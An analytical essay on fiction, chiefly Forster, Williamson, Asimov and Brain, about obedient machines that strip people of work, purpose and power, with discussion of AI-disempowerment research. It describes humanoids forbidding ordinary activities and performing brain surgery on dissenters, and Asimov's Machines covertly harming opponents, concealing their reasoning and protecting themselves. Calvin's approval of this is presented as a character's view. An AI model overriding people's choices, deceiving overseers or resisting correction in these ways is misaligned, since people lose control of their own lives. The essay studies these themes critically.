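# Stories in which obedient machines leave people without work, purpose or power

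## What counts as an obedient machine, and what people can still lose

Some works of speculative fiction imagine machines that work as ordered and still leave most people without an income, an occupation or a say over how they live. The theme goes back at least to E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909). Its two fullest examples are Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano* (1952), in which the machines serve managers and engineers, and Marshall Brain's online novella *Manna* (2003), in which they serve the owners of firms. Writers on AI risk returned to the theme in 2025 and 2026 with scenario stories, which trace step by step how a future could unfold.

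A scene in *Manna* shows the pattern on a small scale. Manna is software that manages staff through headsets, at first in the fast-food chain Burger-G. When an employee, Steven Canis, arrives late for the third time, he works normally for about half an hour before the software sends him to the back of the store, where a security guard is waiting. The voice in his headset fires him, reads him the terms one paragraph at a time and has him confirm each. He may not return to that store for a year or reapply to Burger-G for five. Two guards walk him to his car without a word. A later version of the software exchanges performance records with other employers' Manna systems, after which a worker with a record of lateness finds it nearly impossible to get another job.

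The software works as designed in this scene, applying the penalty for lateness set in the manual. Brain's narrator often speaks of what Manna "wants", as people do about software, but its only purpose in the story is to cut waste for the firms that use it.

Obedient automation means machines that do what the people who command them want, without rebellion or hidden aims. The commander is the person, firm, committee or written rule that issues the instructions. Canis's commander is Burger-G, acting through its manual. Manna is also a fictional case of algorithmic management, in which software schedules, instructs, times, rates or dismisses workers.

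### Whom the machine obeys

AI researchers have a closely related idea. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that by alignment he means intent alignment, the property that "your AI is trying to do what you want it to do". This definition concerns only the AI's motive. If an assistant buys apples for an employer who prefers oranges, honestly believing that the employer likes apples, the assistant has made a mistake but is still aligned. Christiano deliberately keeps the definition narrow to separate the problem of building a willing machine from the problem of what to ask of it.

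The definition also leaves open who "you" are. Christiano's answer shifts from "you" to "we", and his usual example of failure is an AI that wants a lot of paperclips in the long run while humanity wants human flourishing. Who "we" are hardly matters there, since a world of paperclips suits nobody, but it matters a great deal to Canis. Manna does what Burger-G wants, so it is aligned with Burger-G, as far as such software can be said to try to do anything. Canis is the person Manna acts on, and he would only have been out of the store sooner if it had been more obedient.

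In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues use "alignment" more broadly, to mean how well any system, whether an AI, an economy, a culture or a state, satisfies what humans want. Under this definition, aligned machines can operate inside a misaligned economy. The paper argues that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to keep people from losing their influence.

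A rough way to sort stories by this distinction is to suppose that the machine does exactly what its commander wants and see whether the harm goes away. It does in *The Terminator* (1984), where the war begins because a military system turns on the people it was supposed to defend, but not in the Canis scene. The sorting is harder when the machine obeys a written rule instead of a person, as in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), because its makers can come to regret a rule that it follows exactly. Such a machine still counts as obedient as long as it pursues nothing except the rule.

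### Livelihood, purpose and power

People lose their livelihood when they lose the income from their work. They lose their purpose when they lose activities that they and others regard as worth doing, even if their income continues. They lose power when they can no longer change the rules they live under by voting, striking, leaving or refusing.

People can lose their livelihood, purpose or power without losing the other two. In an invented fishing town, the cannery buys machines that do exactly what the owner tells them. Ana, a packer, loses her livelihood. She still runs the lifeboat crew, which everybody in town values, and she and her neighbours still elect a council that could tax the cannery at any time. Tomas, the best filleter on the coast, loses his purpose. The council pays him his old wage for life and he still votes, but nobody needs his skill and the apprentices have stopped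 coming. Ingrid loses power in a version of the story where the owner has persuaded the council to hand the harbour rules and local taxes to software that takes instructions from him, under a charter that no later council can revoke. She still has skilled, well-paid work that she enjoys, repairing the machines, but they can run for months if she strikes, and no other employer is within reach.

Real cases will rarely be so clear-cut, because people's power often comes from their wage. A worker's outside option, in labour economics, is what the worker would have after leaving the job, and the worse it is, the weaker the worker's bargaining position. Once the Manna systems share their records, everyone who still has a job has a worse outside option. The remaining staff feel forced to say yes when Manna phones on a day off to ask whether they can be at a busy restaurant in less than ten minutes,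 because too many refusals lead to dismissal and dismissal now leads to the blacklist.

People across a whole economy can also suffer one of these losses without the others. Kulveit and colleagues describe a "relative disempowerment" in which people keep considerable wealth, through ownership of capital, government redistribution or a basic income, but have less influence over economic decisions. Ingrid's position is a small-scale example. In the "absolute" form, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. The distinction is theoretical, and the paper gives no measured case of either outcome, but it shows that people could have a good average income and still have lost something.

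A loss of purpose is harder to check than a loss of work or power, though a novelist can simply assert it. Lost wages show up in payrolls and lost rights in the law, but a sense of being useful depends on what people and their neighbours value.

### Hopes, fears and control

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) reviews 300 fictional and non-fictional works and sorts the ideas about AI in them into four hopes, each paired with a parallel fear. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) reports an online survey that tested these eight ideas on 1,078 members of the British public. Respondents read a one-sentence version of each idea, in random order and without the pairing. The percentages below are the shares who had heard of each fear and the shares who were concerned about it, meaning they chose 1 to 3 on a ten-point scale from concerned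 to excited.

| Hope | Parallel fear | Had heard of the fear | Concerned about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity | 13% | 38% |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant | 55% | 51% |
| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other | 20% | 51% |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turns against us | 44% | 45% |

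Cave and Dihal argue that control links each hope to its fear. A machine that does all the work brings ease to people who can direct it and live on its output, but it makes other people redundant. In their words, "The conditions required to fulfil each hope also make a dystopian future possible". The British survey responses give this some support. More respondents were concerned than excited about two of the supposed hopes, gratification (30% against 11%) and dominance (34% against 17%), and Cave and colleagues infer that many people saw the same scenario in both the hopeful and the fearful wording.

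"Control" can mean that someone controls the machine or that the people it affects do, though, and the pairs differ in which meaning matters. An uprising requires that nobody controls the machine any longer. Summarising a lecture on the subject, Dihal traces this possibility to the hopes themselves, because a machine would need humanlike qualities to fulfil them, and those qualities would let it choose not to. Obsolescence doesn't require a machine that can choose. A checkout terminal with no will can put a cashier out of work while the shop controls it perfectly well and the cashier has no control. Alienation doesn't require disobedience either, since it sets in when machines cater to people's desires so well that people come to prefer them to one another. A disobedient companion would presumably be less of a danger. Inhumanity, the worry that people will alter their bodies until they are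 more machine than human, also needs no rebellion.

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the source of the word "robot", is an uprising story. *World Making for a Future with Sentient AI*, a paper from the Sentience Institute, describes it as a play in which oppressed robots revolt and wipe out humanity. Čapek's robots are hardly machines in the ordinary sense. According to Centauri Dreams' *Robot at 100* (2021), he insisted in a letter that they were "biological machines", and a living creature, unlike a checkout terminal, can have grievances. The play is a useful contrast to *Player Piano* and *Manna* because its robots kill almost everyone, so the audience cannot learn how people would have fared had the robots gone on working.

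Popular film has mostly followed Čapek. *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI* (Baker, 2024) uses the four pairs to examine well-known films, with *The Matrix* and *The Terminator* among its leading examples. *Minority Report* (2002), which Baker discusses as a film about predictive policing, comes closer to a story about an obedient machine, because its danger is that the police act on a faulty prediction.

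The British survey suggests that fear of obsolescence was at least as common as fear of an uprising. More respondents had heard of obsolescence, more were concerned about it, and more thought it likely to come true (35% against 30%). The survey's wording weakens this comparison, because it described obsolescence as AI replacing people in "jobs, relationships and socialising", which overlaps with alienation. Cave and colleagues acknowledge the slip. The survey also covers only one country and predates the chatbots that most people now have in mind when they hear "AI".

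The four fears have no clear place for the loss of power to somebody else's obedient machine. Loss of livelihood falls under obsolescence, and loss of purpose falls partly under obsolescence and partly under alienation. But Cave and Dihal pair the hope of dominance, or power over others, with the fear that the machines will turn on their owners, and the people being dominated are in danger even if the machines obey. The respondents may have sensed this danger. Military AI worried them more than it excited them, and Cave and colleagues suggest as a reason that people might not identify with "their" military or feel that they control what it does.

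### Slow losses, and five questions for each story

The literature on AI risk has two terms for futures in which people's losses could build up without a machine rebellion. In a multipolar outcome, many actors with powerful AI compete and no single one dominates. In gradual disempowerment, people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation, without AI seizing power.

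Stories of slow loss in this literature often involve many actors. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as a multi-agent risk, in which no single agent causes one defining event, and models a pathway from widespread use of AI through lost jobs to people who cannot afford to live. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such accounts, points out that they share the assumption that AI progress continues without interruption. Brain also makes this assumption, since his Manna gains new powers in each numbered version, but Forster does not, since his Machine breaks down.

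Five questions make the stories comparable with one another and with what has happened since.

1. Who commands the machines? The answer identifies who could change the orders. Burger-G could rewrite paragraph 12.1, and nobody in Canis's store could.

2. What do people lose first? The order matters because people who still have a vote or an effective strike can use it to win back lost income. Ana's neighbours can tax the cannery. If Ingrid's pay falls next year, she has no means of restoring it.

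3. By what steps does the loss happen? Steps differ in how far a reader can test them. That software will telephone a replacement when an employee fails to turn up is a claim about workplaces, and one can go and look. "The machines took over" offers nothing to look for.

4. Why does nobody stop it? Kulveit and colleagues answer with competition: decision-makers who resist the pressure to replace people eventually lose their place to those who do not. The British respondents gave more personal answers. Asked whether they could influence how AI develops, 61.8% disagreed. Some said that they were too old, others that the technology would advance regardless, and 29.6% said that nobody sought or wanted their views. One wrote, "Who is going to ask me?"

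5. Can people undo it? Kulveit and colleagues think that the loss could become effectively irreversible, because economies and states that no longer need human labour would have little reason to give influence back. Stories can answer on a smaller scale. In *Manna* a worker can get off the blacklist once or twice, and after that there is no way back into a job.

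## "The Machine Stops" (1909): dependence on a service that does everything

In Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), nearly everyone lives underground, where one worldwide Machine supplies air, light, food, medicine and conversation. Unlike the displaced workers of *Player Piano* (1952), nobody misses having a job, and most people are content. Over time they lose their physical strength, their understanding of the Machine and finally their means of living without it, so they die when it breaks down.

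### Life in the cell

Vashti, who lectures on music, lives alone in a small hexagonal room. A mechanical armchair carries her around it, and buttons bring her food, clothing, literature and a warm bath. She knows several thousand people, whom she hears through tubes and sees on a glowing plate. The picture leaves out nuances of expression, but she finds it good enough. Her son Kuno lives on the other side of the earth. When she tells him that she feels ill, he telegraphs her doctor, and an apparatus drops from the ceiling to examine her and give her medicine.

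The Machine's service has to be good for the story to work, because people would not come to depend on a bad one. Vashti can have anything the Machine offers, but she has no say in the choices. One of her few complaints is that her bed is too large, and she can do nothing about it because beds are the same size all over the world and adding a second size would require vast alterations to the Machine.

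The Central Committee, the nearest thing in the story to a government, publishes a handbook called the Book of the Machine, where people look up which button to press in any situation. Vashti kisses her copy three times before turning to page 1367 to find the air-ship departure times.

### How people lose their skills

On her way to visit Kuno, Vashti sees a passenger drop his Book on the gangway. In people's rooms, the floor lifts a fallen Book mechanically, but the gangway does not. The man feels the muscles of his arm to see how they have failed him, and the passengers walk over the pages.

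Disuse explains only part of this weakness. Under the society's rules, babies who promise to be unusually strong are killed soon after birth. The narrator defends this as a kindness, arguing that an athlete would be unhappy without trees to climb and rivers to bathe in.

Kuno sets out to recover what he has lost, first by walking up and down the railway platform outside his room until "near" means a place he can reach quickly on foot. He reasons that the workmen who built the city must have had ventilation shafts, finds a gap in the tunnel tiles, and exercises until he can hold his pillow at arm's length for many minutes. Then he climbs a shaft and jumps for a handle in the dark. The escaping air blows him out onto the grass of Wessex, where he survives in a hollow because the Machine's air has pooled there.

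The Mending Apparatus, which repairs the Machine, closes the leak. Its long white tubes, which Kuno calls worms, come up the shaft, wind around his feet and drag him back underground. They also take brushwood and ferns, which suggests that they are clearing the site rather than targeting him. Kuno says that a woman living on the surface came to help him and that a worm killed her by piercing her throat. Vashti concludes that he is mad. The Committee threatens him with Homelessness, which means exposure to the outer air without protection. People underground believe this is certain death.

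### From a fault in the music to the collapse

In the years after Kuno's escape, the Committee abolishes respirators, the masks people need on the surface. A few lecturers complain that they can no longer visit the things they lecture about, then find that a lecture on the sea is just as stimulating when compiled from earlier lectures. People also begin to worship the Machine openly, though they avoid the word "religion". Technicians serve it with "increased efficiency and decreased intelligence". The original designers left full directions, and each successor has mastered a portion of them, but nobody understands the Machine as a whole.

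Vashti hears gasping sighs in her music, and the Committee of the Mending Apparatus promises her a remedy shortly. When she threatens to go to the Central Committee, she learns that it accepts no personal complaints and that she must complain through the Committee of the Mending Apparatus. That committee refuses to say whether other people have complained, because the question is "unmechanical". Her only official channel is therefore the body responsible for repairing the fault, and she cannot use it to find out how far the trouble has spread.

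After a while Vashti no longer minds the sighs that interrupt her music. Other people get used to mouldy artificial fruit, stinking bath water and bad rhymes from the poetry machine. But they cannot get used to going without sleep, and when beds fail to appear all over the world, they suspect a saboteur. The Committee of the Mending Apparatus calms them by admitting that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. People sympathize with the Committee because it has been frank, and they agree to wait. But the only thing that can repair the Machine has now failed, and no person can do its work.

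The air grows foul and the light dim. The authorities ask the inhabitants of Sumatra to learn the workings of the central power station, which is in France. Then the communication system fails everywhere at once and the hum of the Machine stops. The silence alone kills thousands, because they have never been without the sound. Vashti's door still opens because it works on a simple hinge not connected to the power station, and she finds people dying in the tunnel outside.

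### Why no one gave a harmful order

Nobody in the story orders this outcome. The narrator says that the Central Committee announced the great changes but did not cause them, just as kings did not cause the wars of the imperial age. The Committee yielded to pressure from a public that already thought visits to the surface vulgar. Each change removed something that few people were using, so few objected. People would have needed the respirators only in an emergency, which hardly anyone expected.

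The Committee is partly to blame, though. It refuses Kuno's request to become a father because he is the wrong type, and it uses Homelessness to punish people who act on their own initiative. These orders, like the killing of strong babies, are meant to keep people suited to the Machine, but they also leave fewer people able to survive its failure.

Forster's story only partly fits the idea of obedient automation. People become isolated and helpless while the Machine does what they ask, but the mass deaths happen only because it breaks down. Kuno talks as though the Machine had aims of its own, saying that people can no longer make it do their will and that it would let them die if it could run without them. Worn-out machinery that nobody can repair is enough to cause the collapse, whether or not he is right.

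The ending also leaves room for recovery. Vashti finds Kuno in the dark, and they touch and talk directly before an air-ship crashes through the city and kills them. Kuno tells her that he has met people who live on the surface, hiding until the underground civilisation stops. She fears that "some fool will start the Machine again", and he answers that humanity has learnt its lesson. The reader has only his word for both claims, since the narrator never shows the survivors. Almost everyone who stayed inside dies, but if Kuno is right, the species can recover through the people whom the Committee expelled.

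### A machine that decides to leave

John W. Campbell's "The Machine" is about a similar dependence, but his machine can ask whether its service does people any good. Telltale Books' *The Machine* says the story first appeared in the February 1935 issue of *Astounding*, under the pen name Don A. Stuart. By the early 22nd century, the Machine has fed and housed everyone for well over a hundred years, and most people spend their time lounging and playing games. A few take up old skills as a hobby. One of them, Tal Mason, builds a propeller aeroplane, though the Machine forbids flying anything so dangerous. Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) centres on this kind of protection.

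One day every device stops, and the Machine explains why. Beings on a distant planet built it and ordered it to improve their lives. It did all their work, and after many generations they became ignorant and worshipped it as a god. It then left them so that they would have to learn to look after themselves. Now it sees the same decline on Earth, so it is leaving again.

Campbell's Machine still follows its makers' order, but it now takes "improve" to mean improving the race over many generations, not helping the people alive at the time. Those people had no part in writing the order or reinterpreting it. The Machine withdraws without giving them time to prepare, though it points out that the hobbyists know how to grow food. Many people turn to violence and cannibalism, while Mason and a small group rebuild a working community in an abandoned city. The withdrawal is dangerous because people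 depend on the Machine, and its suddenness makes the danger worse. A machine that could foresee the harm could presumably have spent a generation teaching people to farm.

Mason's descendants later move south, where food grows wild. They stop working and begin to worship the memory of the Machine. Campbell thus blames the decline on ease itself, whether or not a machine provides it. Forster more specifically blames dependence on one system that nobody understands, with no working way to report that it is failing. His explanation is easier to test because one can check whether a real service has these features.

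### Handing judgement to an AI assistant

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, looking for people handing their judgement to an AI assistant. Claude.ai is the consumer service of the AI company Anthropic, where the first two authors work, so the company was in part studying its own product.

The paper defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. A transcript seldom shows whether this has happened, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for it. After a first screening, an AI model rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" on three scales:

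- Reality distortion, as when the assistant confirms a delusion.
- Value judgement distortion, as when a user lets the assistant decide who is right or wrong.
- Action distortion, as when a user hands over personal decisions or has the assistant write personal messages.

In a validation test, more than 95% of the AI model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. This is a fairly lenient standard on a four-level scale, and the researchers caution against reading the rates as precise.

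Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, though each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use. The researchers also found signs that users had adopted false beliefs (0.048% of conversations) or acted against their own values (0.018%). They treat these figures as lower bounds, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

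A small group of users relied on the assistant as Vashti relies on her Book, consulting it before almost everything they did. They asked it questions such as whether to shower or eat first, and they worried about running into message limits. Others sent romantic or family messages that the assistant had written for them and regretted it at once, and one summary of such cases includes the phrase "it wasn't me".

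The user ratings suggest why such reliance may go uncorrected. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was well below average when users had acted against their own values, but still above average when they had adopted false beliefs. Unlike Vashti, who notices the sighs in her music before she gets used to them, a user who believes a flattering falsehood sees no reason to complain.

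Developers often train assistants on people's preferences, so Sharma and colleagues tested whether this would make disempowering answers more common. They used a preference model, which scores answers by how well people would like them, on 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out such answers. Choosing the highest-scoring answers did not change the rate of disempowering answers much. Ordinary preference training may therefore do little to remove these answers, though the researchers found no sign that it strongly encourages them.

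In the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The researchers could not identify the cause. New models came out around then, but the mix of people leaving ratings may also have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in the assistant. The study covers one company's assistant and treats each conversation separately, so it cannot show whether anyone became less capable over months of use.

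### Losing a skill without losing control

Sharma and colleagues do not count losing a skill as disempowering in itself. They argue that someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less empowered. The loss matters only if people need the skill to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values. Everyday experience largely supports this view. Most people cannot spin thread or shoe a horse, and few would say they have less control over their lives as a result.

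Losing skills is much more dangerous in Kuno's world than in ours. A driver whose GPS fails can buy a map or ask the way, but the Machine supplies everything, repairs itself and handles complaints about itself, and Kuno's society punishes people who practise the old skills. A second power station, a few engineers who understood the whole system or a store of respirators might have kept many people alive. The comparison with GPS is therefore reassuring only where people have kept some alternative, and an assistant used for judgement, writing and repair leaves fewer alternatives than a navigation aid does.

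Doctors' use of AI gives a narrower test of whether skills fade. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. It compares 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

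The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain some of the fall. Three months is also too short to show whether the doctors' performance would recover or keep declining. Even if AI caused the whole drop, the doctors could still do the examination unaided, so patients would face missed growths rather than the collapse of a health service. The researchers could detect the fall only because the centres still did some colonoscopies without AI.

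## "With Folded Hands" (1947) and "The Evitable Conflict" (1950): machines that obey a kind rule

Forster's and Campbell's characters lose their skills because a machine has made the skills unnecessary. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", robots called humanoids deliberately stop people from cooking, driving and reading, on the grounds that each of these can harm somebody. Their one instruction, which they call the Prime Directive, is "To Serve and Obey, and Guard Men from Harm". Asimov (1950), in *I, Robot*, gave the computers of "The Evitable Conflict" a very similar instruction, and the story's heroine approves of the result. In both stories the machines follow a written rule that no living person can change.

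### Underhill loses his business

The novelette "With Folded Hands" appeared in the July 1947 issue of Astounding Science Fiction, which Campbell edited. Underhill sells androids, clumsy household robots, in the small town of Two Rivers, and he owes the bank money he doesn't have. Walking home one afternoon, he finds a branch of the Humanoid Institute in a building that was not there the week before. It has no human staff. A small black humanoid greets him by name and hands him a booklet of before-and-after pictures, in which a woman toils at a typewriter and then lies on a beach while a humanoid types. The humanoid offers his wife a free trial and tells him it is time to discuss closing his business, since androids cannot compete.

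The next morning a humanoid is waiting in his office with a form that would assign his property to the Institute in exchange for its service. Underhill refuses, saying he prefers to run his own business, support his family and take care of himself. The humanoid replies that the Prime Directive makes this impossible, and that people no longer need to care for themselves because the humanoids exist to do it. It makes no threat, but suggests that he consult a lawyer, leaves the form on his desk and goes.

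Underhill's agency is ruined by evening. One of his three salesmen rings to resign, because he has a humanoid now and it says he doesn't have to work. The only customer wants a refund on an android she bought the week before. It does everything the guarantee promised, but she has since seen a humanoid. The bank's cashier, who has received a statement of the Institute's assets and a very large deposit, tells Underhill that the bank will lend him nothing more and will start bankruptcy proceedings if he can't pay. A consignment of androids Underhill had ordered arrives on a truck with a humanoid crew, because the trucking company has already signed itself over. Stoddard (2006), in *Perfect Servants*, an essay comparing Williamson's story with Asimov's, adds that the bank eventually seizes the business, and that by then the humanoids run the bank.

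Nobody in this sequence breaks the law, and most of the people act sensibly. The salesman would rather not work, the customer wants the better machine, and the cashier has good reason to doubt that an android dealer will repay his loans. Each decision leaves Underhill with worse alternatives. He could hardly take a job behind a counter, since a humanoid serves him at the drugstore that day. Small dealers do fail in roughly this way when a richer competitor arrives with a better product, which makes this the most believable part of the story. The humanoids' prices are harder to believe. They charge nothing for the trial, ask for everything the customer owns afterwards, and have no visible owner who wants a profit.

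### How "guard" defeats "obey"

Underhill's household android is a poor servant, but it obeys. When it clears away a dinner that nobody has eaten, he has to tell it to stop, slowly and in the right pitch, and then it sets the table again. The humanoids understand everything he says and go along with him in small matters. When he shouts at one to get out of his office, it leaves after finishing what it came to say. They refuse any order that would leave somebody exposed to harm, and the range of orders they refuse for this reason keeps growing.

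Underhill runs a stop light while driving home that evening, and a humanoid working temporarily for the police pulls him over. Instead of punishing him, it asks him to drive safely for now and explains that driving is much too dangerous for human beings, so every car will soon have a humanoid driver. It says there will be no need for police once the humanoids supervise everybody completely. Stoddard recounts that the humanoids also stop Underhill's wife from cooking, because kitchens contain sharp tools and hot surfaces, from driving in the country, because human drivers sometimes have accidents, and even from reading novels, which are about unhappy people in dangerous situations.

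The humanoids forbid driving, cooking and novels, although a bad driver can kill a stranger, a cook mostly endangers herself and a novel injures nobody. They forbid all three because they set no lower limit on harm and count unhappiness as harm, since they describe their task as increasing "the happiness and safety of mankind". The Prime Directive also gives no weight to what a person might gain by taking a risk. It lists serving, obeying and guarding without ranking them, but a machine that must never let anyone come to harm has to put guarding first. Almost everything people want to do carries some risk, so the machine can obey very few of their orders. The magazine printed a line under the title that also sets protecting apart from serving and obeying: "To serve and obey mankind was good; to protect—was to destroy!"

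The brain operations follow from the same reading. The humanoids treat unhappiness as harm, so if someone is unhappy at being supervised, they can remove the unhappiness with surgery. According to Stoddard, the operation takes away the impulse to rebel and even the memory of rebelling. The humanoid at the roadside has assured Underhill that it cannot injure any human being, unless to prevent greater injury to another. Operating on a rebel for the rebel's own good would break that promise if the humanoids regarded it as an injury, so presumably they regard it as medical care.

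### The man who wrote the rule

The humanoids override even their creator, Sledge, who lodges with the Underhills. Underhill's wife, Aurora, gave the old man the flat over the garage after she saw him collapse in the street. He comes from Wing IV, the humanoids' home planet, and has been a refugee from them for nearly fifty years. According to Writing Atlas' plot summary, *With Folded Hands*, he saw that the machines he had created made people miserable, but found it was too late to stop them. He and Underhill build a device to turn off the Prime Directive from a distance, but it doesn't work. The humanoids then force Sledge to accept the medical treatment he urgently needs. When Underhill visits him in hospital, he is healthier, and the humanoids say that a brain tumour had made him believe he was their creator.

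The Prime Directive gives its author no special standing, so the humanoids treat Sledge as one more man to guard from harm, and his wishes count for no more than Underhill's. After Sledge's operation, Underhill still knows that the rule had an author who regretted it, but he is too frightened to say so. In the closing lines, reprinted in Galaxy Press' *The Story Behind Jack Williamson's With Folded Hands*, he tells a humanoid that he is perfectly happy and adds, "You won't have to operate on me." A survey of contentment in Two Rivers that evening would have counted him as satisfied. The first humanoid he met claimed that they had eliminated unhappiness on many other planets, and operations and fear like this could make that claim true.

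Williamson sets up the title early in the story. Underhill enjoys working with his hands and once hoped to build power plants. On the evening he meets Sledge, whose scarred hands hold his attention, he has been whistling while repairing a screen door. At the end, Underhill's own hands are folded. He has lost his livelihood in a day and then every activity that made him feel useful, while the humanoids will look after him for life.

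### What Williamson had in mind

Galaxy Press, which published the blog post, quotes a 1991 interview in which Williamson says he wrote the story just after the Second World War, under the shadow of the atomic bomb. He says it came from a general feeling that technology developed "with the best intentions might have disastrous consequences in the long run". He traces its emotional force to his early childhood on an isolated frontier, where adults tried to protect him from everything hazardous. The childhood explanation fits the story better, since the atomic bomb was a weapon and the humanoids behave like anxious parents. Parents may overrule a child because the child will eventually grow up and decide for itself, but the humanoids never expect people to reach that stage.

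Stoddard thinks both sets of machines can stand for the state, especially a socialist state with a planned economy. He compares the humanoids' seizure of every business to the classical socialist programme, and argues that their duty to protect people lets them take away freedom of choice. Williamson seems to have rejected this kind of reading. In a comment under the Galaxy Press post, Richard Centner, a retired army officer, recalls telling him that the story was about well-meaning tyranny. Centner writes that Williamson seemed shocked and said, "That's not it at all", because the story was about the danger of misused technology. This is one man's memory of an old conversation, and "misused" doesn't fit the story well, since nobody misuses the machines. The story supports Stoddard's comparison whether or not Williamson intended it, but an insurer or a hospital could apply a rule against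 harm in the same way as a government.

Williamson then wrote "...And Searching Mind", a three-part serial that began in the March 1948 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction* and became the novel *The Humanoids* (1949). The Barnes & Noble blurb for the novel describes a hidden group of rebels resisting the humanoids as they spread through the galaxy. One opponent defends the worth, dignity and rights of each individual. Yet Stoddard writes that the ending can be read as favourable to the humanoids, and he leaves open whether Williamson meant this seriously or as grim irony. Any approval of the humanoids is hard to interpret because in the novelette they operate on people to remove their discontent, and could also make them praise the machines.

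### Small errors in a perfect economy

Stoddard argues that Asimov and Williamson started from the same basic rules of conduct. Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics are these, in paraphrase:

1. A robot may not injure a human being, or allow one to come to harm by failing to act.
2. It must do what people tell it to do, unless that would break the First Law.
3. It must preserve itself, unless that would break either of the other two.

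The Laws explicitly rank protecting people above obeying them, and the humanoids follow the same ranking in practice. Williamson's directive has no equivalent of the Third Law, but Stoddard points out that the humanoids preserve themselves anyway, because otherwise they could not serve or guard anyone.

In "The Evitable Conflict", four giant computers called the Machines, one for each Region of the Earth, plan the world's economy under the Three Laws. War and famine are over. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, says that it no longer matters who owns a factory, because any owner could use it only as the Machines directed. He insists that nobody forces people to follow the Machines, and that they do so because they know it is the wisest course.

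Byerley has noticed small errors that ought not to exist. In the Eastern Region, waste was about a thousandth of one per cent of turnover in the Machine's first years and is now just under a tenth of one per cent. Several of the errors have led to particular people losing their positions.

| Case | What went wrong | Who lost by it |
|---|---|---|
| World Steel | The company produced too much | Its directors, who are losing their grip on the industry |
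| An iodine plant in the East | The Machine let a more efficient plant open in the same city and gave the owner's side no warning | Rama Vrasayana, who ran the old plant and took a lesser job in the new one |
| The Mexican Canal | A cave-in put the work two months behind | Francisco Villafranca, the engineer in charge, who refused a demotion and quit |
| The Almaden mercury mines in Spain | Output fell | Consolidated Cinnabar, a Northern company, which is selling out to a Spanish group |

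Byerley looks for an explanation. The Machines may be faulty, but Vincent Silver, the director of research, says no human can check them, because people designed a computer that helped to design a more complicated one, and the Machines came out of ten such steps. Somebody may be feeding them false data, but the Northern Region's vice-co-ordinator says they reject any figure that doesn't fit the rest, such as an average July temperature of 57 degrees Fahrenheit in Iowa. Byerley has the steel problem put back to the Machine with a request to explain the discrepancy, and it answers, "The matter admits of no explanation."

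Byerley concludes that people are ignoring the Machines' advice on purpose. He suspects the Society for Humanity, a small association of powerful men, many of them Northern executives who hate being "the Machine's office-boy". Vrasayana, Villafranca, five directors of World Steel and at least one man at Consolidated Cinnabar all belong to it. Byerley plans to outlaw the Society and bar anyone who will not sign an oath against it from executive and technical jobs, which would somewhat restrict civil liberties.

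### What the errors are for

Susan Calvin, an expert on robot behaviour, tells him the plan will fail. She argues first that nobody can really disobey a Machine, because it treats each act of disobedience as data. Suppose the world needs 90 tonnes of steel and a director always makes a tenth less than the Machine advises. The Machine can advise him to make 100, and he will make the 90 tonnes needed while thinking he has defied it. If the Machines can correct for disobedience, then disobedience cannot explain the errors, and the Machines must be making them deliberately.

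Calvin explains that the Machines work for all humanity and not for any single person, so for them the First Law becomes that no Machine may harm humanity or allow it to come to harm. She reasons that economic dislocation harms humanity most, and that the most likely cause of future dislocation is the destruction of the Machines. They must therefore protect themselves first, for humanity's sake, and they do so by easing out the few people who threaten them. Vrasayana loses his plant but can still earn a living, because a Machine may harm a person only minimally and only to save a greater number. Nobody ordered this change to the law; Calvin infers it from the Machines' purpose, much as Campbell's Machine decides for itself what "improve" means.

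She also infers that the Machine would not explain itself because people would be unhappy to learn that they no longer decide their own future, and making them unhappy would be a harm. The humanoids deal with the same unhappiness by operating on people's brains, while Asimov's Machines keep people from finding out.

Calvin admits that her theory is a guess, based on a lifetime's experience with robots. It accounts for everything Byerley has found, but it would account equally well for almost anything else. If a member of the Society prospered, she could say that the Machine judged him harmless. The Machine will not confirm or deny the theory, and no engineer can inspect the Machine. Villafranca's case gives her some support, because he claimed that the Machine's answer was different the first time and that he had followed it faithfully. His superiors assumed he was covering up a mistake.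 If Calvin is right, he was probably telling the truth, and the Machine gave him figures that led to a cave-in. Ngoma, the vice-co-ordinator who describes the accident, remembers that nobody died.

### Why Calvin approves

Byerley protests that the Society must then be right, and that mankind has lost its say in its own future. "It never had any, really," Calvin replies. She says people were always at the mercy of climate, war, and economic and social forces they didn't understand, but the Machines now understand those forces. She accepts that the Machines may be steering toward a simple farming society, a rigid caste system or complete anarchy, since no human knows enough to say what is best. When Byerley calls this horrible, she answers, "Perhaps how wonderful!", because the Machines can prevent the conflicts that those forces used to cause.

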